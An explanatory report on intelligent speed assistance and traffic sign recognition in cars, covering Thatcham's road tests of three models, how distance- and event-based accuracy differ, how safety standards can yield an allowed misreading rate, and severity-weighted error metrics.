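| Urban share | At least 25% | 5–10% | – |
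| Driving in the dark | At least 15% | At least 10% | None |
| Bad weather | Excluded | No exclusion | Excluded |

### What cars achieved on British roads

In 2026, the British testing organisation Thatcham Research published results for three cars it had driven for more than three weeks. The cars covered just over 4,500 miles (about 7,200 km) in total, on many kinds of road, according to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*. The testers measured distance-based accuracy, as in the approval test, and recorded whether the car showed the correct limit each time the limit changed. Autocar reports that they ignored delays of up to 2 seconds.

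| Car | Correct by distance | Correct by event | Changes the car got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% | About 1 in 4 |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% | About 1 in 6 |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% | About 1 in 10 |

All three cars scored above 90% by distance. By event, only the BMW did, and the MG would have missed the 80% target in Euro NCAP's original draft but would pass if the current target is 70%. The Tesla and the BMW scored almost the same by distance, but the Tesla got nearly twice as many changes wrong. Euro NCAP's older ratings did not separate the best car from the worst either. According to Autocar, Euro NCAP called speed assistance "adequate" in both the MG ZS and the BMW 5 Series, which it rated together with the i5.

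The cars also made different kinds of error. Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at Thatcham, told Auto Express that the Tesla was usually wrong by 10 mph, while the BMW's errors were much larger. The Tesla had trouble with LED signs and with country roads, where its map was poorer. All three cars sometimes displayed limits that do not exist in the UK, such as 5, 15 or 100 mph. Thatcham wants manufacturers to add a simple check against the country's list of limits, which would catch these errors.

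These results do not show that the cars should have failed the approval test. Thatcham drove on British roads, where signs are in miles per hour, and its overall percentages do not show whether each car reached 80% on each road type. EU law also does not govern most of these roads. Awan writes that ISA is mandatory in the UK, but the head of roads policy at the AA, a British motoring organisation, says in Highways News' *New car speed limiter demanded by EU cannot be turned off permanently* that it is not. Northern Ireland, however, follows the EU rule.

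Three cars are also a small sample, and Thatcham says their systems represent only 10% of those in new cars. The press reports do not give the number of limit changes, so readers cannot calculate how much of the difference between two cars might be due to chance. The broad pattern is harder to dismiss, because all three cars did 8 to 17 percentage points worse when measured by event than by distance.

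Neither Auto Express nor Autocar printed a reply from the manufacturers or the Commission. A manufacturer could fairly point out that its car exceeded the legal threshold and that the law does not require it to read damaged signs or drive through fog without errors, but this would not justify the rule itself.

There is little road evidence besides Thatcham's. Claims Journal reported that in the Belgian test of Tesla's FSD, the car frequently exceeded the speed limit. But FSD also chooses the car's speed, so the speeding could have come from either its driving software or a misread sign.

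### Why the two measures give different scores

The table shows how three faults would affect a car's scores on a hypothetical 100 km drive. The drive has ten stretches, each beginning with a new speed limit. Two are motorway stretches of 40 km each, and the other eight are 2.5 km each.

| Fault (invented example) | Wrong distance | Correct by distance | Correct by event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong limit on two short stretches | 5 km | 95% | 80% |
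| Wrong limit on one motorway stretch | 40 km | 60% | 90% |
| Every limit correct, but 500 m late | 5 km | 95% | 0% |

Distance-based accuracy gives one motorway stretch the same weight as sixteen short ones, while event-based accuracy counts every stretch equally. The two measures differ most for the late car, which is right for 95% of the distance but gets no event right because it misses the 2-second deadline every time. In a 500 m village, this car would show the village's limit only as the driver was leaving.

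If all the wrong distance follows from limit changes that the car got wrong, the two scores are linked by

$$\text{share of distance wrong} = \text{share of events wrong} \times \frac{\text{average length of an error}}{\text{average distance between events}}$$

The MG was wrong for 8.7% of the distance and at 25.7% of the changes. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.34, so its average error lasted about a third of the average distance between changes. For the BMW, with 1.61% and 9.7%, the ratio is about a sixth. The errors probably tended to fall on short stretches, and the cars probably also corrected some of them before the next change, for example at a repeated sign. Thatcham's totals cannot be used to determine how much each contributed.

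### The case for each measure

Distance-based accuracy measures how much of a journey the driver spends with the correct limit on the display. If a car misses a motorway limit and shows the wrong one for 40 km, the driver has far more opportunity to act on the error than if it lasts 100 m. The measure is also less sensitive to scoring details, because a tester does not have to decide where an event begins, whether a false change followed by a return to the correct limit is one error or two, or whether a display that changed after 2.1 seconds was late.

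Its weakness is that it gives most credit for the easiest part of the task. On a long stretch with a constant limit, the car only has to keep displaying the same number, and most drivers know the limit anyway. Drivers need help when the limit changes, especially if they missed the sign. Thatcham therefore wants regulators to add event-based accuracy to the approval test, and Al-Ani told Auto Express that the minimum should probably be 90%.

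However, event-based accuracy would be a poor replacement for the distance rule. It counts an error that the car corrects after 200 m the same as one that lasts half an hour. The score also depends on the route, since a city where the limit changes at every second junction produces many more events than a country road. Neither measure accounts for the size of an error.

The EU would do best to keep the distance rule and add an event-based minimum for each road type. The approval test already has an event-based part, but its three numbered signs are too few and too easy to show the weaknesses of a car like the MG. The technical service could count the limit changes during the 400 km road test with little extra work, because it already has to establish the correct limit for every kilometre.

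It is less clear that the minimum should be 90%. Thatcham justifies its demands by citing driver acceptance, and according to Awan it considers even the BMW's 90.3% too low for widespread acceptance. But it has not published evidence that drivers begin to trust a system at any particular score. Like the 90% in the BSI audit, Thatcham's minimum is a judgement, not based on the harm that errors cause.

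### Do errors make drivers switch ISA off?

Driver acceptance matters because even a perfect recogniser doesn't help a driver who has switched it off. EU law allows drivers to turn ISA off, but it has to come back on each time they start the car. IIHS's draft protocol cites a Swedish trial in which several thousand drivers used different kinds of ISA for more than a year, and speeding violations fell with every kind.

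Al-Ani says that people turn ISA off because it is inaccurate. If a driver is doing 50 km/h in a 50 zone and the car displays 30, the driver appears to be 67% over the limit. In a car with acoustic warnings, the European Commission's rules then require a sound within 3 seconds, for up to 5 seconds. A few such warnings on the way to work might lead many people to turn the system off.

Surveys give this explanation only limited support. Which?, the British consumer organisation, found that 46% of users switched speed assist off some of the time, but most of them said they felt they did not need it. Some may have felt that way because the system was often wrong, but drivers who trust their own judgement or want to drive faster could just as well give the same answer.

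Even an accurate car can annoy its driver by beeping whenever the driver is speeding. When the Commission was drafting the regulation, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for road safety, asked it to remove the acoustic warning. The ETSC cited a 2020 study in which drivers found sound the most annoying form of feedback. The Commission kept the acoustic warning as one of several options.

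ISA does not seem to be the most unpopular system among professional drivers. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports that, of more than 500 truck drivers, 16% switched off ISA and 56% switched off lane keeping. The 16% is not directly comparable with the 46% from the Which? survey, because the two groups drive different vehicles and answered different questions.

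Better data should exist, because Article 4 of the regulation obliges manufacturers to report how much of the time or distance drivers have ISA switched on, how long they wait before switching it off, and how often they observe or override the speed limit the car has determined. Approval authorities had to combine these figures and send them to the Commission on 7 July 2024 and then at least every six months for two years. Article 4 does not require the Commission to publish them.

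Even the full figures would not show whether errors lead people to switch ISA off, because they do not include the driver's reason or the correct limit. A driver who ignores a false 30 limit on a motorway therefore counts as overriding the limit, just like one who speeds past a school. To tell the two apart, the Commission would have to compare the figures for each car model with that model's accuracy on the road, preferably for each event. If drivers switched ISA off much more often in cars like the MG than in cars like the BMW, and the warnings were similar in both, Thatcham's explanation would be much better supported.

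## How can an allowed error rate be derived from the harm a misread sign can do?

Engineers can derive an allowed error rate by working backwards from an accident that a misread sign could cause. They decide how often they would tolerate such an accident and estimate how many misreadings lead to one. The resulting limit could replace one chosen by judgement, like Thatcham's 90%. The arithmetic is easy, but it depends on a few inputs that are hard to measure.

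### From the hazard to the recogniser

The first step is to name the hazard, which is something the car does, not an error in its software. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) gives the example of a 60 km/h limit misread as 120, which could lead to dangerous speeding. If cruise control automatically adopts the misread limit, the hazard is that the car accelerates on its own. If the car only displays the limit, the driver would have to accelerate, which is a different and probably rarer hazard.

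The engineers then set a tolerable rate of harm and link it to the hazard. ISO 21448, the standard for functions that can be dangerous without any fault, contains an example of this step. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, give its formula as

$$A_H = R_{HB} \times P_{E|HB} \times P_{C|E} \times P_{S|C}$$

$A_H$ is the tolerable rate of harm, and $R_{HB}$ is how often the car behaves hazardously, for example by accelerating towards a wrong speed limit. The other three terms are the probabilities that the hazardous behaviour happens where it can do harm, such as on a street a child is crossing; that nobody brings the situation under control; and that the harm is as severe as the kind in question. Dividing $A_H$ by the product of these three probabilities gives the tolerable rate of the hazardous behaviour.

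The last step is to divide that rate among its causes. Putze and colleagues criticise the standard's example for leaving this out, since the same harm can usually come about in several ways. A car might also accelerate because its map is out of date or because the camera picked up a sign for another road. They propose adding up every combination of a triggering condition $T$ (a circumstance, such as rain, that sets off the behaviour), a hazardous behaviour $B$ and a hazardous event $E$:

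$$P(\text{harm}) \le \sum_{T,B,E} P(T)\,P(B|T)\,P(E|B,T)\,P(\text{harm}|E,B,T)$$

The sum is an upper bound because it counts an accident with several causes more than once. Suppose the car is allowed one dangerous event per million hours, split equally among four causes: misreadings, missed signs, old map data and signs for other roads. Misreadings may then cause only one event per 4 million hours.

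### How ISO 26262 grades the risk

ISO 26262 uses the same factors but sorts them into classes instead of multiplying probabilities. Analysts list the ways a system could malfunction, pair each malfunction with the driving situations where it could do harm, and rate each pair for severity, exposure and controllability.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
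| 0 | No injuries | Almost never | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
| 4 | – | High probability | – |

A lookup table in the standard turns the three ratings into an ASIL. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the shortcut of adding up the class numbers. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A sum of 6 or less, or a zero in any class, means QM ("quality management"), for which the standard requires only ordinary quality control.

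If a malfunction made cruise control adopt a limit of 80 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, analysts might rate this S3 because a pedestrian could die, E3 because the car is often in such zones, and C1 because the driver only has to brake. The ratings add up to 7, which gives ASIL A. If the analysts expected drivers to react less reliably, they might choose C2, which gives ASIL B, or C3, which gives ASIL C. If the car only displayed the 80, they might choose C0, which gives QM. *SAFARI* (2026), a test of how well language models carry out such analyses, treats the ASIL as a fixed result of the three ratings, so analysts need judgement only to choose the ratings.

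The analysts assign the ASIL to a safety goal, such as "the car shall not accelerate because of a wrong speed limit". *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains that every requirement derived from that goal inherits its ASIL. The ASIL determines how rigorously the developers must work, but not how many signs the recogniser may misread.

### Why the hardware targets do not fit a network

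ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware faults, such as a chip that stops working. Texas Instruments (2020) lists them as at most 100 failures per billion hours (100 FIT) for ASIL B and C, and 10 FIT for ASIL D. It gives no target for ASIL A, the grade that Alagarswamy and colleagues thought might apply to a recogniser that helps regulate speed.

Applying these targets to misreadings would be a mistake. Random faults occur in individual parts at unpredictable times, and a second chip can take over when the first one fails. A trained network always produces the same output for the same image. If it misreads an image of an overgrown sign, every car with that software will misread the same image, and a second copy of the network will repeat the error. ISO also states that the hardware part of the standard does not address "nominal performance", which is how well the electronics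 work when nothing is broken.

An error rate still makes sense for a network whose answers are fixed, because the images it receives vary. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) defines the rate as the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs that the network gets wrong. The rate therefore depends on the roads and the weather as well as on the software, and the same recogniser can have very different rates in two countries.

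### What ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 ask for instead

Under ISO 21448, analysts do not use ASILs and check only whether severity and controllability are above zero. If both are, they must set an acceptance criterion, which describes the level of risk that is still reasonable. They then look for triggering conditions, such as low sun, and define validation targets, values that serve as evidence that the criterion is met. They must also show that no known scenario poses an unreasonable risk to particular road users, even if the average risk is low.

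The standard names several principles for choosing the criterion. The new system might have to be at least as safe as what it replaces, prevent more harm than it causes, or keep its risk as low as reasonably practicable. But Putze and colleagues point out that the binding parts of the standard do not require anyone to express the risk as a number. So a manufacturer can comply without calculating an allowed error rate.

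ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the requirements to the AI component. Developers derive them from the safety requirements for the whole system, a definition of the inputs the component will receive, safety analyses, and weaknesses found in operation. If the component meets a requirement for only some of its inputs, they must tell the developers of the surrounding system, according to Patel and Jung (2026) in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*. For example, a recogniser might stay within its allowed error rate in dry weather but not in rain. The car's designers could then stop cruise control from adopting new speed limits when the wipers are on.

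*AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024), published shortly before ISO/PAS 8800, supported a separate integrity level for AI, which was still only a concept. ISO/PAS 8800 gives developers more guidance on AI than the two older standards do, but they still have to work out their own error rates.

### Can a component below ASIL A cause harm?

A recogniser that only displays signs might well receive the grade QM. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), who work for the chipmaker Qualcomm, argue in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* that the safety of a component with this grade still needs further examination. Their example is a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways while still supervising the car.

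In the example, the perception software mistakes a road beside the motorway for the motorway itself. The car offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and the car may leave its lane and hit something. Abbaspour and colleagues rate severity S2, exposure E2 and controllability C2, which add up to 6 and therefore to QM under ISO 26262. ISO 21448 excludes exposure at this stage and requires an assessment of the remaining risk, because severity and controllability are both above zero.

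The argument is sound, because a QM rating covers only malfunctions, and software that works as built can still put a car on the wrong road. But the example does not show that the risk is too high, because Abbaspour and colleagues assume that it exceeds the acceptance criterion.

Abbaspour and colleagues also show how hard it is to derive a software requirement from such a criterion. Their sample criterion is at most one undesired event per million kilometres. One of their sample requirements allows one false classification of the road per ten hours, or per 1,000 km at 100 km/h. The two figures are consistent only if at most 1 in 1,000 false classifications leads to an undesired event. They do not estimate that share. They propose measuring the risk in tests and tightening the requirements until the risk is low enough.

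### A worked example

In a short example calculation for a sign recogniser, a dangerous event occurs when a misreading makes cruise control adopt a speed limit that is far too high and the driver does not correct it in time.

| Input (all figures invented) | Value |
|---|---|
| Tolerable rate of dangerous events | 1 per million hours |
| Signs that the car passes | 20 per hour |
| Share of misreadings that raise the limit dangerously | 5% |
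| Share of these that the driver fails to correct | 1 in 100 |

The allowed misreading rate is

$$\frac{1/1{,}000{,}000}{20 \times 0.05 \times 0.01} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

This can be checked over a million hours of driving, in which the car passes 20 million signs and misreads 2,000 of them. Of these misreadings, 100 raise the limit dangerously, and the driver fails to correct one of these. Someone who drives for an hour a day would encounter a misreading about every 500 days.

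An error rate of 1 in 10,000 is a thousand times stricter than the 10% in the BSI audit, and showing that a recogniser achieves it would take very many test signs. The result also changes in proportion to each input. If 20% of misreadings raised the limit dangerously, instead of 5%, the allowed rate would fall to 1 in 40,000. Using a single percentage is also a simplification, because reading a 30 as an 80 is worse than reading a 50 as a 70.

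The allowance covers only misread signs. If the engineers reserved half of the tolerable rate for missed signs and outdated map data, the recogniser could misread at most 1 sign in 20,000.

### Why rain needs its own limit

An average of 1 in 10,000 can hide a much higher rate in bad weather. Suppose that 5% of driving, and so 5% of the signs, is in rain, and that the recogniser makes all its errors there. It may then misread

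$$\frac{1/10{,}000}{0.05} = \frac{2}{1{,}000}$$

of the signs in rain and still meet the average. During those hours the rate of dangerous events is 20 per million hours instead of 1.

For the same average error rate, the total harm stays the same only if drivers correct errors as reliably in rain as in sunshine, but rain also makes signs harder for people to read. If drivers in rain fail to correct 1 in 20 dangerous misreadings, there are 100 dangerous events per million hours of rain. Because rain is rare, that is 5 per million hours of all driving, which is five times the tolerable rate even though the recogniser still misreads exactly 1 sign in 10,000 on average.

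Rain therefore needs its own limit, an allowed worst-case error in the sense of the BSI audit. With the less reliable driver, it would be 1 in 50,000. Separate limits also remove the need to predict how often customers will drive in rain. An average over several conditions can never be higher than the rate in the worst of them, which Patel and Jung express as an inequality. If the recogniser stays within 1 in 10,000 in every kind of weather, it therefore does so in any mixture of them. The test drives in each kind of weather still have to be representative.

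Patel and Jung also describe a case where an error limit set in clear weather did not hold in rain. They studied software that detects cars with a laser scanner and rejects uncertain detections. They set the rejection threshold in clear weather so that, on average, at most 10% of the accepted detections in a frame would be wrong. In one test with this threshold, the share was 9% in clear weather and 17% in rain. A common measure of how well the software separated right from wrong detections had not worsened, so it did not reveal the increase in errors.

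This evidence is weaker than it looks because frames from one recording show much the same scene. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead of frames, they had too few recordings to tell whether the limit was met in rain. The rain and clear recordings also differed in location and traffic.

### From signs to images

Developers usually measure errors per image, so they have to convert a limit per sign into a limit per image. Suppose the car reads each sign in 10 frames and takes a majority vote, and the recogniser misreads 5% of frames. If the errors are independent, the probability that six or more frames are wrong is

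$$\sum_{k=6}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.05^k\, 0.95^{10-k} \approx \frac{3}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

This is far below the allowed 1 in 10,000. Mishra and colleagues' system keeps 5 frames. In a vote over that many, three or more frames would be wrong about 12 times in 10,000, which is too often.

Voting does not reduce errors if the recogniser misreads every frame of the same sign. A sticker on a sign is there in every frame, and so is the glare of a low sun. In the extreme case, the recogniser reads all 10 frames correctly for 95% of signs and all 10 wrongly for the other 5%. The error rate per image is still 5%, but the rate per sign is also 5%, which is 500 times the allowance.

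Real recognisers lie in between, but even a few signs that are misread in every frame are enough to exceed the allowed error rate. If the recogniser gets every frame wrong for 1 sign in 1,000, the error rate per sign is at least ten times too high, however well the vote works for the rest. Those signs would account for only 0.1 of the 5 percentage points of error per image, so a developer could easily overlook them. A safety limit should therefore apply to complete encounters with signs, though the error rate per image can guide development.

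### Two derivations from outside driver assistance

Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, calculated how often an automated car may overlook the vehicle in front on a German motorway. They used the mean time between failures (MTBF), where a failure is a collision with severe or fatal injuries. In 2019 there were 19,980 such accidents on German motorways over 252.8 billion km. At an average of 100 km/h, that is about one every 130,000 hours of driving. They wanted automated cars to be 10 to 100 times better than people, and one of their targets was a million hours between failures.

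They then used drone recordings of motorway traffic to estimate how often an overlooked vehicle would lead to a collision. A car was in such a situation 19.9% of the time, mostly because it was closing in on a slower vehicle. Dividing one failure per million hours by 0.199 gives about 5 perception errors per million hours. Oboril and colleagues state the requirement as fewer than 1 error per 100,000 hours.

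For comparison, Oboril and colleagues tested a research detector on 1.4 hours of laser scanner recordings, assuming that every overlooked vehicle was standing still. The detector made serious errors in 17 frames, or about 12 per hour, which would mean a severe collision every 0.4 hours. However, the 17 frames involved only three overlooked vehicles. Counting each vehicle once would make the time between collisions almost six times as long. They acknowledge that their model treats every frame as a new situation and want to include the duration of errors in future.

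The calculation has no term for a driver who steps in, because the car drives itself. It also assumes that perception errors and dangerous situations are independent. Heavy spray could make both more likely at the same time, and the true collision rate would then be higher than the calculated product.

Pai's derivation is closer to driver assistance. It concerns a camera system that warns pilots of "No Entry" signs while they taxi. The pilots are still responsible for spotting the signs, so an earlier safety assessment classed a failed warning as minor. US aviation guidance allows minor failures a probability of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. The assessment divided this probability among the parts of the system, accounted for flight length and the number of signs, and allowed the sign detector to miss 2 signs in 10,000 taxi operations.

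The system takes 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign and confirms the sign if the detector finds it in at least 6. The warning therefore fails if the detector misses the sign in 7 or more. If misses are independent between images, a miss rate of 12.4% per image would bring the warning to its maximum allowed failure rate. Pai sets the limit at 10% per image, which results in about 5 missed signs in 100,000. The earlier assessment had used a different formula, required only 5 detections and allowed a miss rate of 19%.

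Pai concedes that successive images are not independent but argues that the formula can still be used to set the requirement, though not to prove that the detector meets it. This argument works only because Pai also keeps the limit of 2 in 10,000 for the whole system. If all 12 images failed together, a detector with the permitted 10% error rate per image would miss 1 sign in 10, which is 500 times the limit. Pai also leaves out false alarms and confusion with other signs, and says that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

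### How reliable is the driver?

In the worked example, drivers' corrections raise the allowed error rate a hundredfold. If drivers failed to correct 1 dangerous misreading in 10 instead of 1 in 100, the allowed rate would fall from 1 in 10,000 signs to 1 in 100,000. If they never corrected any, it would be 1 in a million. The share of misreadings that drivers correct is the most uncertain input in the example, and a manufacturer could obtain a lenient limit by assuming attentive drivers.

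There are reasons to doubt the 1 in 100 figure. A driver who saw the 30 sign will probably notice the car accelerating to 80, but speed assistance is most useful to a driver who missed the sign. Drivers may also pay less attention when the recogniser is accurate. After 500 hours without a misreading, many would stop checking, which could make each remaining error more dangerous. Abbaspour and colleagues raise the related concern that drivers may not know under which conditions a hands-off driving function is safe to use.

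Putze and colleagues make the general point that such probabilities depend on the system and need their own evidence. A figure measured in cars that ask the driver to confirm each new limit would not apply to cars that adopt it automatically. A manufacturer could measure how drivers respond by showing wrong limits in a driving simulator to people who have used the system for some time. Until it has this data, it should assume a pessimistic value.

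### Who decides what is tolerable?

The tolerable rate is a decision about how much risk other people should bear, so it can't be found by testing. In aviation, Pai could take the starting figure from published official guidance. Oboril and colleagues had to choose their own, using the accident record of human drivers as a reference. Carlton and Eshete's *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Management Profile for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023) leaves the choice to the company's management. That profile is for cars with more automation than driver assistance, but the manufacturer has the same freedom under the procedure that Germany and Japan proposed to the UN group.

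Even a rate that seems strict for a single car, such as one dangerous event per million hours, would mean 3,000 dangerous events a year if 10 million cars each drove for 300 hours annually. Most might end without a crash, but pedestrians and other drivers would bear part of the risk without having chosen the system. This is a good reason for a public authority to set the rate.

If speed assistance prevents many accidents by reducing speeding, an allowed error rate too low for any recogniser to meet would also do harm, because it would keep the system out of cars. Weighing the harm prevented against the harm caused, as ISO 21448 permits, could justify a higher allowed rate. This argument is strongest for a system that only displays speed limits and warns the driver. A manufacturer that connects the recogniser to cruise control adds a new way to cause harm, and would have to show that the connection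 itself prevents enough accidents to make up for it.

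## Which KPIs separate dangerous misreadings from harmless ones?

To check a limit on dangerous misreadings, developers have to count them separately from harmless ones, because average accuracy treats both alike. They start from a confusion matrix, a table with one row for each true sign type and one column for each type the recogniser can report. Cell $C_{ij}$ holds the number of signs of type $i$ that the recogniser reported as type $j$. Correct readings lie on the diagonal, and every other cell counts one kind of misreading, such as a 30 read as an 80.

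### Recall and precision

For a single sign type, four numbers are enough. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, trained a network on GTSRB for a function that drives the car on motorways and hands control back to the driver at roadworks. Their results for the construction sign were:

| True sign | Network reports a construction sign | Network reports another sign |
|---|---|---|
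| Construction sign | 470 (true positives, TP) | 10 (false negatives, FN) |
| Any other sign | 10 (false positives, FP) | 12,149 (true negatives, TN) |

Recall is the share of real construction signs that the network correctly identifies. Precision is the share of its construction sign reports that are correct.

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{470}{480} \approx 98\% \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{470}{480} \approx 98\%$$

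Each missed construction sign lowers recall, and each false alarm lowers precision. A sign type's per-class accuracy is the same as its recall.

Including the true negatives would hide the missed signs. The network was right 99.8% of the time about whether an image showed a construction sign, but a network that never reported one would still be right 96% of the time, even though its recall would be zero.

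Herd and Burton prioritize recall because a car that misses a roadworks sign keeps driving itself into the work area, whereas a false alarm only makes the driver take over unnecessarily. They consider even 98% recall insufficient.

False alarms matter more for a warning that drivers can switch off, and precision can be much lower on the road than on a test set. About 4% of the test images show construction signs. Suppose only 1 in 1,000 signs on the road is a construction sign. Out of 100,000 signs, the network would find 98 of the 100 construction signs. If it still raised 10 false alarms per 12,159 other signs, there would also be about 82 false alarms. Its precision would be 54%, so almost half of its warnings would be wrong.

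A KPI for recall alone would be easy to satisfy, because a recogniser that reports a construction sign every time has 100% recall for construction signs. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, warn that relying on one measure tends to produce systems that pass their acceptance test but behave in unintended ways. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires manufacturers to report at least the false negative and false positive rates for perception, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021).

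### Weighting errors by severity

Recall for a sign type is the same whichever wrong sign the recogniser reports. Hawkins and colleagues point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 affects safety less than misreading it as 70, yet both errors lower the recall for 40 mph signs equally.

A severity-weighted error rate gives each confusion its own weight $w_{ij}$. With $N$ signs in total,

$$E_w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij}\,C_{ij}$$

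If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary error rate. The next table shows invented results for two recognisers, each tested on 1,000 signs of three types.

| True sign | A reports 30 | A reports 50 | A reports 80 | B reports 30 | B reports 50 | B reports 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 990 | 10 | 0 | 990 | 2 | 8 |
| 50 | 28 | 970 | 2 | 2 | 970 | 28 |
| 80 | 0 | 20 | 980 | 0 | 20 | 980 |

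Both recognisers read 98% of the signs correctly and have the same recall for each type. Their precision, averaged over the three types, is also 98%. But B reads 36 signs as an 80 that really show 30 or 50, while A does so only twice. Suppose a reading that is too low gets a weight of 1, a 30 read as a 50 gets 2, and a 30 or 50 read as an 80 gets 20. Then

$$E_w(A) = \frac{48 \times 1 + 10 \times 2 + 2 \times 20}{3{,}000} = 0.036 \qquad E_w(B) = \frac{22 \times 1 + 2 \times 2 + 36 \times 20}{3{,}000} = 0.249$$

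B's weighted error is about seven times A's.

These weights suit a cruise control that adopts the limit. A manufacturer whose system only warns the driver might worry more about readings that are too low, because they set off false warnings. If it gave those readings a weight of 5 and all others a weight of 1, A would score 0.084 and B 0.049, so B would now be the better recogniser.

EU and Euro NCAP accuracy targets do not weight errors by size, so developers and researchers choose their own weights. In *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Kamale and colleagues (2023) assign a cost in euros to each confusion between ten GTSRB sign types, based on estimates for items such as fines and vehicle damage. They think a reading that is too low can also be dangerous, and that reading a 30 mph sign as a stop sign is worse than reading it as 15 mph.

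One sign recognition system picks the sign with the lowest risk instead of the most probable sign. On blurred and noisy images, it often chose the construction sign, because the car then only slows down and proceeds with caution. This raised the share of correct driving actions by nearly 20%. On a dashboard, however, the same choice would give the driver a false warning of roadworks.

In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida give harmless errors a weight of 0, minor errors 1 and severe errors 10. Some of their ratings are hard to defend. They rate a 120 speed limit read as 60 as severe, the same rating they give a 60 limit read as 120. They also rate it harmless to read a stop sign as a general danger sign, although a car that relied on that reading would not stop.

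They convert the weighted error into a safety score, $1/(1+E_w)$, and used it to compare ways of combining three networks. In one version, networks with a lower weighted error had more influence on the result. In the other, the language model GPT-4o set each network's influence. On 6,315 GTSRB images, the results were:

| Who or what set the influence | Accuracy | Severe errors | Minor errors | Safety score |
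|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.50% | 13 | 42 | 97.35% |
| Weighted error | 98.40% | 11 | 24 | 97.92% |

The more accurate version was therefore not the safer one by this score. But the difference of two severe errors could easily be chance, and when Gao, Wen and Machida repeated the comparison on a new random half of the test set, both versions made 14 severe errors. The scores are also so close together that a reader could miss a real difference. Even a recogniser that made a severe error on every image would score 9%.

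Another weakness of a weighted total is that a reduction in harmless errors can offset an increase in dangerous ones. With the cruise control weights above, removing 20 readings that are too low would offset one additional misreading of a 30 sign as an 80. A requirement should therefore also set separate limits on the most dangerous confusions. If the weights are estimates of the expected harm from each confusion, the developer can compare the total with the error budget derived from the tolerable rate of harm.

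### Safety scores for objects and lanes

Most safety-weighted scores are designed for vehicle and pedestrian detection. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (2018) proposed a table of penalties, with the highest for mistaking a pedestrian for background. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020) describes a scene in which a detector found five of nine objects with no false alarms, giving it a precision of 100% and a recall of 56%. Its safety score was 0 because it had missed a cyclist whom the car could have hit.

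Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, combine object and lane detection in one score. They estimate each object's criticality between 0 and 1, partly from the time left before a collision. It is close to 1 with one second left and close to 0 with four. They multiply this by the likely severity of the collision, calculated from accident statistics. The worst error then counts 16 times and the second-worst 4 times, so that many good detections can hardly hide a dangerous miss.

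They combine the object score $S_{obj}$ with a lane score $S_{lane}$ as follows:

$$S = 1 - \left(\frac{(1-S_{obj})^5 + (1-S_{lane})^5}{2}\right)^{1/5}$$

The fifth power makes the result closer to the lower score than the average would be. Scores of 0.9 and 0.3 combine to 0.39, while their average is 0.6. A last step adjusts the result for combinations of errors, for example by lowering it if the car has misjudged its lane and also missed an object in that lane.

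Gamerdinger and colleagues tested the score on 159 scenarios from the DeepAccident dataset, each with a collision between two vehicles. For object detection, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.974. The combined safety score averaged only 0.552. In one scenario, the simulated detector missed a car approaching a junction from the left. As the cars drew closer, F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93, while the object safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04.

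This is evidence that the score is sensitive to dangerous misses that barely change F1. Gamerdinger and colleagues used statistical models of detectors, which they could set to produce dangerous misses, so the result doesn't show that the score predicts crashes on real roads.

The score does not cover traffic signs, which Gamerdinger and colleagues want to add in future. The time to a collision would be of little use for signs, because a misread sign does harm later, through the car's speed. The severity part is easier to transfer. For a pedestrian of age $A$ whom a car hits at $V$ km/h, they use this probability of death:

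$$P = \frac{1}{1+\exp(8.0941 - 0.0012\,V^2 - 0.0525\,A)}$$

For a 40-year-old, this gives 0.7% at 30 km/h, 4.8% at 50 km/h and 84% at 80 km/h. If cars hit pedestrians at the speed on the display, reading a 30 as an 80 would raise the probability of death about 21 times as much as reading it as a 50. Drivers usually brake before an impact, so these are not realistic weights, but they suggest that the weights of 2 and 20 in the example above may be too close together.

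Another approach avoids weights by expressing each error as a physical quantity. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) measure a false alarm by the speed the car would needlessly lose, and a missed object by the hardest braking needed to avoid it. In one recording, a detector reported a non-existent object for 19 seconds, which would have slowed the car by 26 km/h. Between 65% and 93% of the errors they examined fell below their thresholds for a critical error.

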